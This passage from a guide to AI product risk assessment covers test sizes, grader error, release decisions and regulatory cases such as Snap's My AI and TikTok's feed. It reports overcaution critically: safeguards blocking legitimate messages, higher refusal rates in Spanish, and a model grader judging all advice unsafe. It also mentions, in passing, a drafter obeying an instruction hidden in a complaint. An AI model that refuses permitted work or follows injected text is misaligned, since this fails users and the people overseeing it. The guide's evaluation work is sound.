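Insults are much harder to rule out with a random sample. Without safeguards, the team expects an insult in one of every 50,000 drafts. To show that the rate is lower, it would need 150,000 drafts with no insults. To confirm its forecast of one in 250,000 with safeguards, it would need 750,000. Testing only heated conversations reduces the number to 1,500, since 3 ÷ 1,500 is 0.2%.

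This saving depends on knowing how common heated conversations are. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) shows how exposure can be measured from real use. The company analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of those in the United States were specifically about elections or voting. Requests that broke its election rules appeared in about 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. If that share refers to the whole sample, it is about five conversations, and another week could easily have produced two or ten.

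The marketplace would have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If its staff read 10,000 past messages and find 20 in heated conversations, the true exposure could plausibly be anything from 1 in 800 to 1 in 320. At 1 in 320, a failure rate of 0.2% would mean 31 insults a month instead of 20. These figures exclude insults in calm conversations, so it is worth testing a few thousand ordinary messages as well.

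A single failure raises the upper bound from 3 ÷ *n* to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, and two raise it to 6.3 ÷ *n*. One insult in 1,500 heated conversations would therefore leave a bound of 0.32%, above the threshold. Good products will often fail this test. If the true rate is 0.1%, half of what the team allows, the test will turn up at least one insult almost four times in five. A larger test that allows a few failures is fairer, but it costs more to run.

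False claims are common enough to count directly. The threshold is 29 in 2,000, or 1.45%, rather than 2%, to allow for chance variation in the sample. With 30 or more, the team could no longer be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%.

Repeating a test until the feature passes makes the result worthless. Suppose 1% of the feature's replies to suicidal people are bad. A new set of 300 cases has a 5% chance of producing no bad replies, and a team that tries ten sets has a 40% chance of at least one such result. The assessment should therefore list every run, including the failures, and what the engineers changed between runs. Keeping some cases hidden from the engineers also helps, because they may otherwise adjust the instructions until the model handles only the conversations they have seen.

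### When the cases do not represent real use

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the ones that will arise, and either assumption can fail. If an employee writes ten conversations about suicide and a program makes 30 versions of each by changing the names and items, the 300 cases give the team little more information than the original ten would. With ten cases and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 26%.

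The mix of test cases also matters. Suppose the reply drafter handles every direct message about suicide correctly but fails on 5% of the indirect ones, such as the message from the seller who is giving everything away. If only 30 of the 300 test cases are indirect, the feature has about a one in five chance of passing with no failures. If half of the real messages are indirect, the feature would produce 25 × 5% = 1.25 bad drafts a month, two and a half times the supposed maximum.

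A team that writes its own cases will tend to write direct ones, because they are easier to think of. Crisis counsellors can supply indirect cases, as can old messages from the app if the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) allows their use. The team should also report results for direct and indirect cases separately. If 150 indirect cases produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for indirect messages is 2%. The 1% bound for the whole set doesn't apply to indirect messages alone, and these are the most likely to go wrong.

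How users write can matter as much as what they write about. Real users misspell words, switch between English and Spanish mid-sentence and send five short messages instead of one long one. Test conversations that an employee has typed neatly are likely to be easier for the model.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The *grader* that applies the content rules can be a person or a model. At a minute per draft, people would need about 33 hours to grade the 2,000 drafts about items. The marketplace can do that once but would struggle to repeat it after every change to the instructions, so it will want a model to do most of the grading.

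The grader will make two kinds of mistake. Its *sensitivity* is the share of bad drafts that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable drafts that it passes. Suppose that people have checked a sample of its work and found a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. If the grader flags 3% of the drafts, the true share of bad ones is:

(share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

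(0.03 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 2.2%

The grader's false alarms add about one percentage point and its misses subtract about 0.2, so the raw figure is too high. For common harms, the raw figure is usually too low, because there are more bad drafts to miss. The correction formula dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about both the grader and the test.

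That second uncertainty can be large. Say the 3% comes from 2,000 drafts, and the team measured the grader on 100 bad drafts and 400 acceptable ones. The interval then runs from 0.6% to 3.6%, too wide to tell whether the feature meets a limit of 2%. Most of the width comes from the specificity, which depends on four false alarms among the 400 acceptable drafts. With 2,000 acceptable drafts, the interval would narrow to between 1.3% and 3.3%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide which kind of draft to label more of.

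For rare harms, reading the drafts the grader flags is more useful than applying the formula. A grader with 99% specificity will wrongly flag about 15 of the 1,500 drafts in heated conversations, and a person can read those in a few minutes. Missed insults are a bigger problem. If the grader catches only 90% of insults, a clean result from 1,500 drafts is no stronger evidence than a clean result from 1,350 drafts with a grader that catches them all. The team would need about 1,670 drafts to make up the difference.

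The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this assumption can fail when people use one set of human labels to compare two models. For example, new instructions might make the reply drafter's false claims less frequent but more plausible. The grader would then miss more of them, and the improvement would look bigger than it is. In two lines, the assessment could follow the paper's recommendation to state whether a result is raw or corrected, how many human labels it is based on, and what the grader's error rates are, with intervals.

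### How well model graders agree with people

Percent agreement is a poor guide to a grader's quality. If 2% of drafts are bad, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 98% of the time. Researchers therefore often use *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

In 2023, Magooda and colleagues had people and GPT-4 rate 266 answers from 1 to 5 for how well a source text supported them. The scores matched exactly in 60% of cases and came within one point in 80.5%. Later graders have done better in some tests. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* reports a kappa of 0.86 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a person who judged whether 185 responses in English, Chinese or a mixture gave usable harmful help. Because only one person labelled the responses, it is hard to know how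 far another person would have agreed.

In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three people and two models rated the severity of 80 samples. On final responses, models and people gave exactly the same score 86.7% of the time, and the models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. *IndicSafe* (2026) used 18 bilingual annotators and a much larger sample of 3,000 responses in South Asian languages and English. Its grader, GPT-4o, reached an average kappa of 0.64, and many disagreements were over borderline cases.

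These results are mostly about openly dangerous requests, and the reply drafter's failures are subtler. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six model graders on violent requests and on advice in regulated fields such as finance. The graders were fairly reliable on violence and unreliable on advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe, on the grounds that a model should not give any, while the other graders disagreed. Another grader, Command-A, gave the same safety verdict across six languages 98.67% of the time, but its agreement score after correcting for chance was only 0.09, because it labelled nearly everything the same way.

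The researchers compared the graders with each other, not with people, so it is unclear which grader was right. They did not test Spanish, and stronger models now exist. Still, the pattern fits Microsoft's experience. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that model graders worked well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but less well in specialised fields such as medicine, where the team turned to experts.

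For the reply drafter, this suggests using a model to check drafts for insults and people to judge whether a massage device is safe for someone with a pacemaker. Two people should label the same few hundred drafts in each language before anyone trusts the model grader. If they cannot agree, the content rules need more work, and a better grader will not help.

### Testing the product that will ship

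Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (October 2026) reports results from seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The nonprofit commissioned a firm called Dewey Digital to ask them common voter questions about 63 close races, using the exact wording of popular Google searches. The firm had collected 151,872 answers by publication. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated, compared with about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

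According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. Developers use that interface to build their own products, and it does not necessarily include everything in Anthropic's app. The nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results on the web interface. If so, missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. Asking the same questions on both interfaces in the same week, and reporting the results separately, would show how much the error rate depends on the interface.

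Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, however much it applies in this case. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how the company added official information about registration, deadlines and polling places to ChatGPT. Someone who tested only the underlying model would miss this. The news outlet Proof News reported a similar issue in its article "Different Answers, Same Model", after Claude refused to answer a question about climate change from the outlet's testing tool, which also used developers' interfaces.

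The marketplace has a simpler problem than outside testers because it controls its own app, but its engineers may still find it convenient to send test conversations straight to the supplier's model. They would then see bad replies to suicidal messages that the app's filter would have stopped, and they could miss failures that the app itself causes. For example, if the app sends only the last ten messages to save money, the model might offer a refund in a long dispute because it did not receive the seller's earlier refusal. Tests that supply the whole conversation would not reveal this failure.

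The team should run its final tests through the app, on a phone, with the same instructions, filters and settings that users will have. It should record the model's version and the date. If the supplier later replaces the model or an engineer rewrites the instructions, the results apply to an earlier version of the product, and the team has to repeat at least the tests for critical harms.

### Testing for over-blocking

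A feature that never produced a draft would pass all three tests in the table, so the team needs another test to measure how often the safeguards stop legitimate messages. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that several well-known safety benchmarks treat refusal as the desired response. In their own study, graders judged separately whether a response was safe, whether it was helpful and whether it was a refusal. The marketplace could do the same.

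Harmless messages that resemble dangerous ones make good test cases. The reply drafter should help with messages about kitchen knives or a breast pump, and with a buyer who writes "I'm dying to see it". In Spanish, *me muero de ganas* means much the same, and a filter that reacts to the verb *morir* ("to die") may hide the button from an enthusiastic customer. The team can write a few hundred such messages, half in each language, and count how many get a usable draft. Because the messages are deliberately difficult, the results show where the filter fails but not how often it fails in ordinary use.

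The team can run the filter on past conversations to test the register's assumption that 0.1% of them are wrongly flagged. At that rate, 50,000 conversations should produce about 50 alarms, nearly all false, which one person can read in an afternoon. That person should also count the alarms separately for each language, because the rate may be higher in Spanish than it is overall.

The voting test found a gap of this kind. Innovating for the Public Good reports that 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. These figures combine deliberate refusals with technical failures, so they do not show whether cautious safeguards were to blame, but either one leaves the voter without an answer.

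### When testing turns up a new harm

Suppose a person grading drafts about items notices one that ends "Message me on WhatsApp and we can sort out payment there". People often write this on marketplaces, so the model has learned to write it too. A buyer who pays outside the app loses the app's payment protection. Nobody listed this harm in the assessment, and the grading rule covers only false claims about the item, so the draft passes.

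The grader should have a way to report drafts that follow the rules but seem wrong, such as a third label. It also helps to have people read a few hundred drafts that the model grader has accepted, since a model that follows the rules closely will pass the same flawed sentence every time. If a search of the 2,000 drafts finds 14 similar ones, the rate is 0.7%, or about 14,000 drafts a month.

The harm then goes through the same steps as the others. The team writes a harm statement, rates it, and finds an owner and a safeguard, perhaps a filter for phone numbers and the names of other messaging apps. It adds a row to the content rules and a test with a threshold. Similarly, when Microsoft's red team finds an unfamiliar harm, it helps define a new category and builds tests to measure it. For example, to explore how people might misuse persuasive models, the team connected one to speech software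 and showed that the combination could run voice scams.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attacking and fixing the system, because new safeguards may introduce new risks. A filter for phone numbers might block a seller who gives the number of a repair shop, and an instruction never to mention payment might stop the model from answering a simple question about the price. After a fix, the team should therefore rerun the old tests along with the new one, using conversations that the engineers did not see while making the change.

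## Deciding on release and updating the assessment

Suppose the reply drafter passes two of its three tests. Graders find 22 false claims in 2,000 drafts about items, below the limit of 29, and no insults in 1,500 heated conversations. It fails the third test because the app shows two bad drafts in 300 conversations with a suicidal person, where the team's limit was zero. Both drafts reply to indirect messages in Spanish. The launch is three weeks away, and someone has to decide whether to go ahead.

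### What comes to the release gate

A release gate is a point at which a product may not go further until named people approve. Most products pass more than one, for example before a limited trial and again before the full launch. The people who decide need a file short enough to read before the meeting:

- the current description of the feature, with any changes since the first assessment
- the risk register, with the most severe remaining risks at the top
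- every test run, including the failures, next to the limits the team set in advance
- any question still marked "unknown"
- the harm the safeguards cause, such as the number of legitimate conversations they block
- the plan for monitoring the feature and switching it off
- objections from anyone who worked on it

Teams often forget to find out how long it would take to switch a feature off. Microsoft's 2022 Standard required teams to record the longest it could take to turn off a feature or restore the previous version everywhere. The reply drafter produces about 7,000 drafts an hour, so if switching it off takes two days, users receive more than 330,000 additional drafts after the company discovers a fault.

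Missing a release criterion did not always stop a launch under those rules. If a system missed its criteria for reliability and safety, the team had to reassess the intended uses. If people could not oversee a system as well as planned, the team and its reviewers had to agree on a written plan for managing the gap until the team could close it. That rule leaves open whether the product could launch in the meantime. A marketplace should decide this before testing starts. The simplest rule is to stop the launch if the product fails a test for a critical harm.

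### Who decides

Buyers and sellers bear the residual risk, but someone at the company accepts it for them. The more severe the harm, the more senior that person should be. For the reply drafter, the product manager could accept low risks and a director from outside the product team could accept medium ones, but only the chief executive could accept high ones. The head of user safety is responsible for the filter for suicidal messages, so she should not also accept the risk that remains, because she would be judging her own work. But she should be able to stop the launch, and the chief executive should have to give written reasons for overruling her.

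The product's managers know the feature best and have to deal with its failures, which is a reason to leave the whole decision to them. But they also have launch dates and usage targets, and may be tempted to treat two bad drafts in Spanish as a minor detail. A separate body has no such targets and can apply the same standard to every product. But its members know each product less well and can easily have too much to read. Microsoft handled more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024 and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026, or almost 50 a week.

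Microsoft combines the two approaches. According to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), product teams must discuss how they are handling risks with experts from the company's responsible AI community, who can add requirements, before deploying a generative AI application. Each group also has an accountable executive who oversees how it follows the company's AI policies. Under the 2022 Standard, the central Office of Responsible AI decided how to proceed when a system failed the extra criteria that applied to some sensitive uses. In ordinary cases, the team only had to consult its reviewers.

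Outsiders can't easily tell how often the reviewers prevail. In its 2026 account of release reviews, Microsoft gives the number of cases and describes several products that launched, but does not report how many launches reviewers delayed, narrowed or refused. The report is more informative about a smaller example, a chatbot that answers customers' questions on Microsoft's websites. The teams behind it run automated tests of safety and of how well its answers match their sources, and they halt deployment if the results fall short. A rule like this protects users even when managers are in a hurry, provided nobody can lower the required standard just before release.

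A company with 40 employees cannot set up a separate office, but it can ask a manager from another product, who has no stake in the launch, to approve or refuse the release.

Anyone who disagrees with the decision should be able to add a signed objection to the file, giving their reasons and the evidence that would change their mind. The decision-maker should reply in writing. For example, a Spanish-speaking tester might object that the indirect messages all came from counsellors in Spain, and that Mexicans would phrase them differently. If someone is later harmed, the company can check whether it overlooked the danger or dismissed a warning. Lawyers may dislike these records because a court could demand them, but an employee who objected could also testify, and a file that omitted the objection would then look worse. Some people will not openly oppose a launch their manager wants, so they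 need another way to raise concerns. Microsoft has updated its whistleblower policy, partly to cover concerns about AI.

### Six possible decisions

| Decision | What it would mean for the reply drafter | Does it suit this failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Launch in both languages on the planned date | No. The company would be ignoring a limit it set for a harm that could kill someone |
| Release with conditions | Launch now and improve the filter within 60 days | No. The promise does not protect anyone who writes in the first 60 days |
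| Limited trial | Launch for 1% of the planned volume | No. A suicidal person would appear about once in two months, so the trial would put people at risk and provide almost no evidence |
| Delay | Improve the filter, then test it on 300 new conversations | Yes, at the cost of a later launch |
| Narrowing | Launch in English and hide the button in Spanish conversations | Possibly, if the English version passes by itself |
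| Abandonment | Cancel the feature | Not yet. It would make sense if repeated repairs failed, or if the necessary safeguards left little of the feature |

Finding two bad drafts in 300 raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 2.1%. At 50 such conversations a month, that upper bound means roughly one bad draft a month instead of one every two months.

A team may want to narrow the release to keep its launch date. Suppose half of the 300 conversations were in English and none of those produced a bad draft. The English version has still not passed, because 150 clean conversations give an upper bound of 2% on the rate of bad drafts, which is twice the limit. The team also chose English after seeing that it had done well, which makes the result look better than it is. The team should therefore test 300 new English conversations before launching in English.

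If they produce no bad drafts, the company can start a limited trial in English while the engineers work on the Spanish filter. The trial's purpose would then change to measuring the rate of false claims and finding out how people use the button. This decision disadvantages Spanish speakers, some of whom needed the feature most. The file should therefore give a date for the Spanish retest and name the person responsible, or the company may never do it.

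In May 2026, Microsoft limited the release of Copilot Health to selected users in the United States aged 18 and over, a group that resembled the people in its earlier user research. It released Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and schedule meetings, through an early-access programme in March and to customers generally in June. Microsoft says this approach limits exposure while the team checks whether its safeguards work, but it has not published the results of the trials.

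Conditions work better for less severe failures. If the reply drafter had instead made 33 false claims in 2,000 drafts, the company could reasonably have launched it on condition that sellers confirm any measurement before sending. A condition needs an owner, a deadline and a consequence for missing it, such as switching the button off after 60 days unless a new sample of drafts passes.

### Apple's notification summaries

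Apple had to narrow its notification summaries after release. This Apple Intelligence feature condenses several notifications from the same app into one sentence. In December 2024 it turned BBC alerts into a false report that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two more false alerts that carried the BBC's logo. One announced, before the world darts final took place, that Luke Littler had won it. The other said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

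The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the BBC complained in December and Apple did not respond until January. Apple then promised an update that would make the role of AI clearer. Critics said this did not go far enough, and in mid-January Apple announced that it would suspend the summaries for news and entertainment apps. It kept summaries for other apps, displayed in italics. The suspension came in a software update, so phones without the update presumably continued to show news summaries.

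Before launch, Apple had published a fair amount about its testing. In June, Apple (2024) reported using 750 sample responses to evaluate each kind of summary. It acknowledged that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance", but reported that they did not amplify sensitive content in over 99% of examples designed to provoke this. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, a technical report from July, describes how trained employees graded summaries on five qualities, including whether the original text supported them. The graders rated 74.9% of notification summaries "good" and 10.0% "poor". Apple's model did better overall than three comparable ones.

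A summary counted as poor if it failed on any one quality, so the 10% includes clumsy summaries as well as false ones. Apple also didn't report results for news separately from other notifications, although the same error does very different damage in different apps. If a summary garbles a family's dinner plans, they can open the messages. A false headline about a murder suspect can harm him, mislead readers who never open the article, and damage the BBC's reputation. An assessment that rated severity for each type of app might well have led Apple to leave news out from the start.

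It is not publicly known whether Apple made such an assessment. The company said it had risk policies for individual features, with advice from ethicists and legal experts. It does not appear to have published the policy for notification summaries, the results the feature had to achieve before launch, or the names of those who approved it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Apple overlooked the danger to news, rated it low, or knowingly accepted it.

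News summaries returned in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26, and later in the finished system. Users now choose which categories of app to summarise. The summaries appear in italics with the notice "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", and users can report a concern (MacRumors, *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps*, 2025). Anyone who switches them on for news also sees a red warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." (9to5Mac, *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*).

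The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders had asked Apple not to restore the feature until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. Apple concedes in its warning that the risk remains. No company could meet that standard with current models, so the demand amounted to a permanent ban. Apple could have published error rates for news summaries before and after its improvements, but does not appear to have done so. Only the seller would see a warning on the reply drafter, whereas the labels reach the person who might be misled, although that person still has to check the summary.

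### What reopens an assessment

An assessment describes a product at one time, but the product and its users both change. Microsoft's 2022 Standard required teams to review and update their assessments at least once a year, whenever they added an intended use, and before each new stage of release (requirement A1.3). It is unclear whether the rewritten version keeps this or the other 2022 requirements.

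The annual review helps catch gradual changes. The reply drafter's team might adjust the instructions 30 times in a year without any one change seeming important enough to reopen the assessment, but together the changes could produce a feature that nobody has assessed.

A1.3 does not mention new models or languages, although Microsoft does review such changes. It reported that its 2024 cases included a growing number in which teams had upgraded the underlying model or added languages. A marketplace should have a longer list of triggers:

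| Change | Example | What the team has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier releases a cheaper model | All tests for critical harms, and samples for the others |
| New language | The company adds Portuguese | Content rules, examples and every test, with native speakers |
| New age group | The app admits users of 13 to 15 | The search for harms to children, and the legal check |
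| New data source | The model receives the order record | The privacy assessment, and tests for leaked addresses |
| New use | The app sends drafts without waiting for the user | Almost everything, because nobody reads the draft first |
| Incident | A buyer is burned after a draft failed to mention the danger | The entry for that harm, and similar entries in other features |
| Higher rates than assumed | Heated conversations are more common than forecast | The figures in the register, and the release decision if a risk is now too high |

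Some of these would also be significant changes under the UK's Online Safety Act.

Test results for one model don't show how well its replacement performs, even when the replacement looks like a routine improvement. For example, Apple has since announced a third generation of models for Apple Intelligence, built in collaboration with Google. These may well write better summaries, but Apple would have to measure again to find out, because the grades from 2024 are for earlier models.

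An incident can also affect more than one product. When Microsoft confirms a problem in one AI service, it opens cases for other services that use similar models. If the reply drafter follows an instruction hidden in a buyer's complaint, the marketplace should also check its feature for summarising conversations, which reads the same complaints.

### When a supplier changes the model without notice

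The marketplace must know about a change before it can reopen its assessment. It should require notice in the contract and ask the supplier for a version of the model that will stay the same until a stated date. Suppliers may still adjust their own filters or retire the old version early, so the team also needs its own way to detect changes.

One method is to send the same 500 invented questions about items through the app every day and have a model grade the drafts. If the grader normally flags about 10, the count should reach 20 by chance only about once a year. If a change to the model doubles the rate of flagged drafts, each day's test has roughly an even chance of reaching 20, so the team will probably find out within three days. The test costs little and uses no private messages.

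The alarm has two weaknesses. If the grader is also a supplier's model, it can change too, and if it becomes stricter, the results look the same as if the reply drafter had got worse. The team can check for this by having the grader mark a fixed set of old drafts that people have already labelled. The daily questions also don't show how the drafter handles suicidal messages, so the team should run the test set for those messages every week and investigate even a single bad draft.

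After an alarm, the team can return to the previous version if the supplier still offers it. Otherwise, the team should hide the button until the tests for critical harms pass again. If a supplier refuses to promise any notice, the company should record this as a risk in the register and name an owner for it.

### Replacing forecasts with measured rates

Once people use the feature, the team can replace its guesses about exposure and failure with measurements. The app's logs give the share of drafts that users send unedited. For other rates, people have to read a random sample of real conversations, if the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) allows it. Suppose the reply drafter eventually launches in both languages and produces the expected 5 million drafts in a month:

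| Rate | Forecast | Measured | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts sent unedited | 30% | 45% | More of every kind of error reaches buyers |
| False claims in drafts about items | 2% | 1.3% (26 in a sample of 2,000) | 26,000 bad drafts instead of 40,000 |
| Heated conversations | 1 in 500 drafts | 1 in 200 (50 in a sample of 10,000) | 50 insults a month instead of 20, if the model still insults the reader in 0.2% of them |

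The model makes fewer false claims than the team expected, but buyers hardly benefit. If sellers send 45% of the bad drafts unedited, 11,700 false claims a month go out that way, compared with a forecast of 12,000. The engineering lead might therefore achieve more by getting sellers to read the drafts than by improving the model further. The policy lead has to reconsider the "low" rating for insults because it was based on a forecast that was too low.

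Random samples do not work for the rarest harms. If 5 million drafts include 50 suicidal messages, a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none of them. The team can instead read the conversations that the filter flagged and those it scored just below the alarm threshold. This will reveal some of the filter's misses, but not the harmful messages that it scored as completely harmless.

User reports cost little to collect and can reveal harms that nobody predicted, but they are a poor measure of how common a harm is. If 11,700 buyers each receive a false claim and one in 100 reports it, the company gets only 117 reports. A larger report button could double that number even if the drafts stayed the same. Many buyers will blame the seller because they do not know that a model wrote the message. A suicidal person who receives a cheerful reply is unlikely to report it.

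The people who report problems also differ from ordinary users. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which just over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. The most frequent subjects were malicious use, command injection, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Security researchers look for such problems, but a buyer who ends up with the wrong lamp is unlikely to write to a security centre.

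Some harms don't show up in any single report. In *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the non-profit AI Forensics tested the model behind Apple's summaries. When summarizing 200 generated news stories, the model mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time if that person was white and more than 80% of the time if Hispanic or Asian. Each summary could be accurate, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to complain. AI Forensics accessed the model through Apple's developer interface, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, so the notification feature itself may behave somewhat differently.

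The marketplace can look for similar patterns by running 500 invented conversations twice, changing only the buyer's name. If buyers called Mohammed get colder replies than buyers called Oliver, the team has found a harm that complaints would not have revealed and should add it to the register.

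## How to tell whether an assessment is adequate

A reviewer has to judge an assessment by its reasoning and evidence, because whether a product later causes harm doesn't reliably show how careful the team was. The High Court in England described a suitable standard in a 2019 case about police use of facial recognition. An organisation must "exercise reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration", and it fails if it relies on something demonstrably false or if its work is clearly lacking. Judges can still disagree about how to apply this standard. The High Court thought the police had done enough, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal found their assessment deficient.

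### Snapchat's My AI

My AI is a chatbot in Snapchat, Snap's messaging app, and runs on technology from OpenAI. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes how Snap assessed it. Snap began considering the feature in January 2023, and its first data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is dated 24 February. Three days later, it launched My AI for paying Snapchat+ subscribers. A second version of the DPIA is dated 13 April, and Snap released the chatbot to all UK users on 19 April.

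While My AI was limited to subscribers, about 35.5% of its daily UK users were aged 13 to 17. In April, when everyone got access, this age group made up about 13% of its monthly UK users. Daily and monthly figures are not strictly comparable, but the trial group was probably much younger than the later audience. A team planning a limited trial should check who will be in it, even if starting with subscribers seems cautious.

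Snap asked the ICO for a meeting in March, but the meeting took place the day after the general launch. The ICO then asked informally to see the DPIA. Snap declined, calling it a "live document", so on 19 May the ICO formally demanded every version. The third version is dated the same day and the fourth a week later. By 5 June, Snap had given the ICO unredacted copies of all four.

On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice because it had provisionally concluded that none of the four versions of Snap's DPIA met the legal requirements. It proposed to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until the company had a compliant DPIA. Snap sent a fifth version on 22 November, and in May 2024 the ICO decided that it complied and took no enforcement action.

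### What Snap added

| Subject | First four versions | Version of November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of data | No adequate explanation of how Snap used messages for advertising, or how long it kept each kind of data | A step-by-step account of what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements, did with the data, including storage periods |
| Scale | An unspecified number of users | Daily and monthly users in the UK, the EU and worldwide |
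| Effect of generative AI | Little on how a chatbot differs from a search engine | A discussion of whether people would tell a chatbot more sensitive things |
| Ratings | Single words such as "probable" and "significant", without reasons | Seven risks, each with reasons for its likelihood and severity, and the expected effect of the safeguards |
| Alternatives | None | Safeguards that Snap had considered and rejected, with reasons |
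| Users aged 13 to 17 | A statement that the risks were "compounded" for them, but no extra measures in the first two versions | A separate assessment against the 15 principles of the ICO's code for children's services, and measures for this age group |
| Security | Policies that supposedly almost eliminated a risk, with no explanation of how | Specific limits on which staff could read conversations, and for how long |

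Snap's measures for teenagers were fairly concrete. Snap takes the lower of a user's stated and estimated age and tells OpenAI's model whether the user is under 18, so that its answers on subjects such as alcohol suit the user's age. It also shows teenagers a notice telling them to ask an adult if they are unsure about an answer. Parents could see whether their child was using My AI, and Snap later let them switch it off.

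Earlier versions of Snap's assessment listed a notice telling users not to share confidential information as a safeguard. Snap later moved this instruction to a support page without explaining why, although it had evidence that users were sharing sensitive data. A reviewer could easily have caught this fault by comparing the notice in the app with the assessment.

Snap also recorded the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" in all four early versions, and marked it "accepted". A company that finds a high remaining risk must consult the regulator first, and Snap had not done so. Snap said that the rating was a mistake and that its real conclusion had been "medium". Staff had copied the error from one version to the next, it said, without anyone noticing. A senior executive signed a statement saying so. The ICO accepted the explanation, but noted some inconsistency in Snap's account of a process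 the company had called "careful, thorough and rigorous".

If Snap's explanation is right, everyone who approved those documents overlooked the most important rating in them. In *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*, data protection lawyer Ruth Boardman recommends an automatic check for any assessment that records a high remaining risk. This would catch risks wrongly rated high but not those wrongly rated low, which are more dangerous because nobody has a reason to look at them again.

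### What the ICO did not decide

The ICO judged Snap's assessment of My AI as it stood on 22 November 2023, almost nine months after the first launch. It did not decide whether Snap's conclusions were correct. For example, Snap concluded that people would probably be "more tentative" with My AI than with ordinary search services, though many people would expect the opposite of a chatbot that Snap had described as an "AI best friend". The ICO accepted only that Snap had considered the question.

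A DPIA can therefore be adequate in law and still contain doubtful predictions. The decision shows that a DPIA can cover content risks, because the ICO takes "rights and freedoms" to mean more than privacy. Snap's seven risks included biased, harmful or misleading answers, and teenagers relying on the chatbot too much for emotional support. But the published decision contains no figures for how often My AI gave such answers. A reviewer needs such figures, as well as a good explanation of the risk, to judge whether a text feature is safe enough to release.

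### TikTok's "For You" feed

The European Commission went further than the ICO by testing a product itself and comparing the results with the company's assessment. On 6 November 2026 it announced preliminary findings against TikTok, whose "For You" feed recommends more of whatever a user has been watching. Watching hundreds of videos in a row about sadness or body image can do harm, even though a single one may not. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* covers both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its attempts to reduce it. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that the Commission said TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own assessments but had not analysed them properly.

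TikTok's 2025 report illustrates that criticism. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) points out that TikTok gave a single set of ratings to "Online Engagement Risks", a broad category that covers dangerous challenges and extended use as well as rabbit holes. It rated severity as medium-high, probability as likely, and the risk after safeguards as medium. TikTok discussed adults and minors separately but did not give each group its own ratings. A reader therefore cannot tell how likely a 14-year-old is to receive a long run of videos about self-harm, or how bad TikTok thought that would be.

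The reply drafter's register would have the same fault if it gave a single "harmful tone" rating to both insults and bad replies to suicidal people.

TikTok's evidence did not match its safeguard either. The company tries to break up runs of similar videos that follow its rules, but it did not disclose how much repetition it allows. To support the rating of medium, it cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules. As Isola notes, removals do not show whether a user still gets a fifth permitted video on the same theme. The number of similar videos people see in a row, with and without the safeguard, would have been useful evidence.

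Commission officials told journalists that they had obtained internal documents and analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They found that TikTok's efforts to vary the feed were ineffective, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. They are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, but this also prevents outside researchers from checking the findings. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". The company can challenge the evidence before any final decision.

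### Meta's scam advertisements

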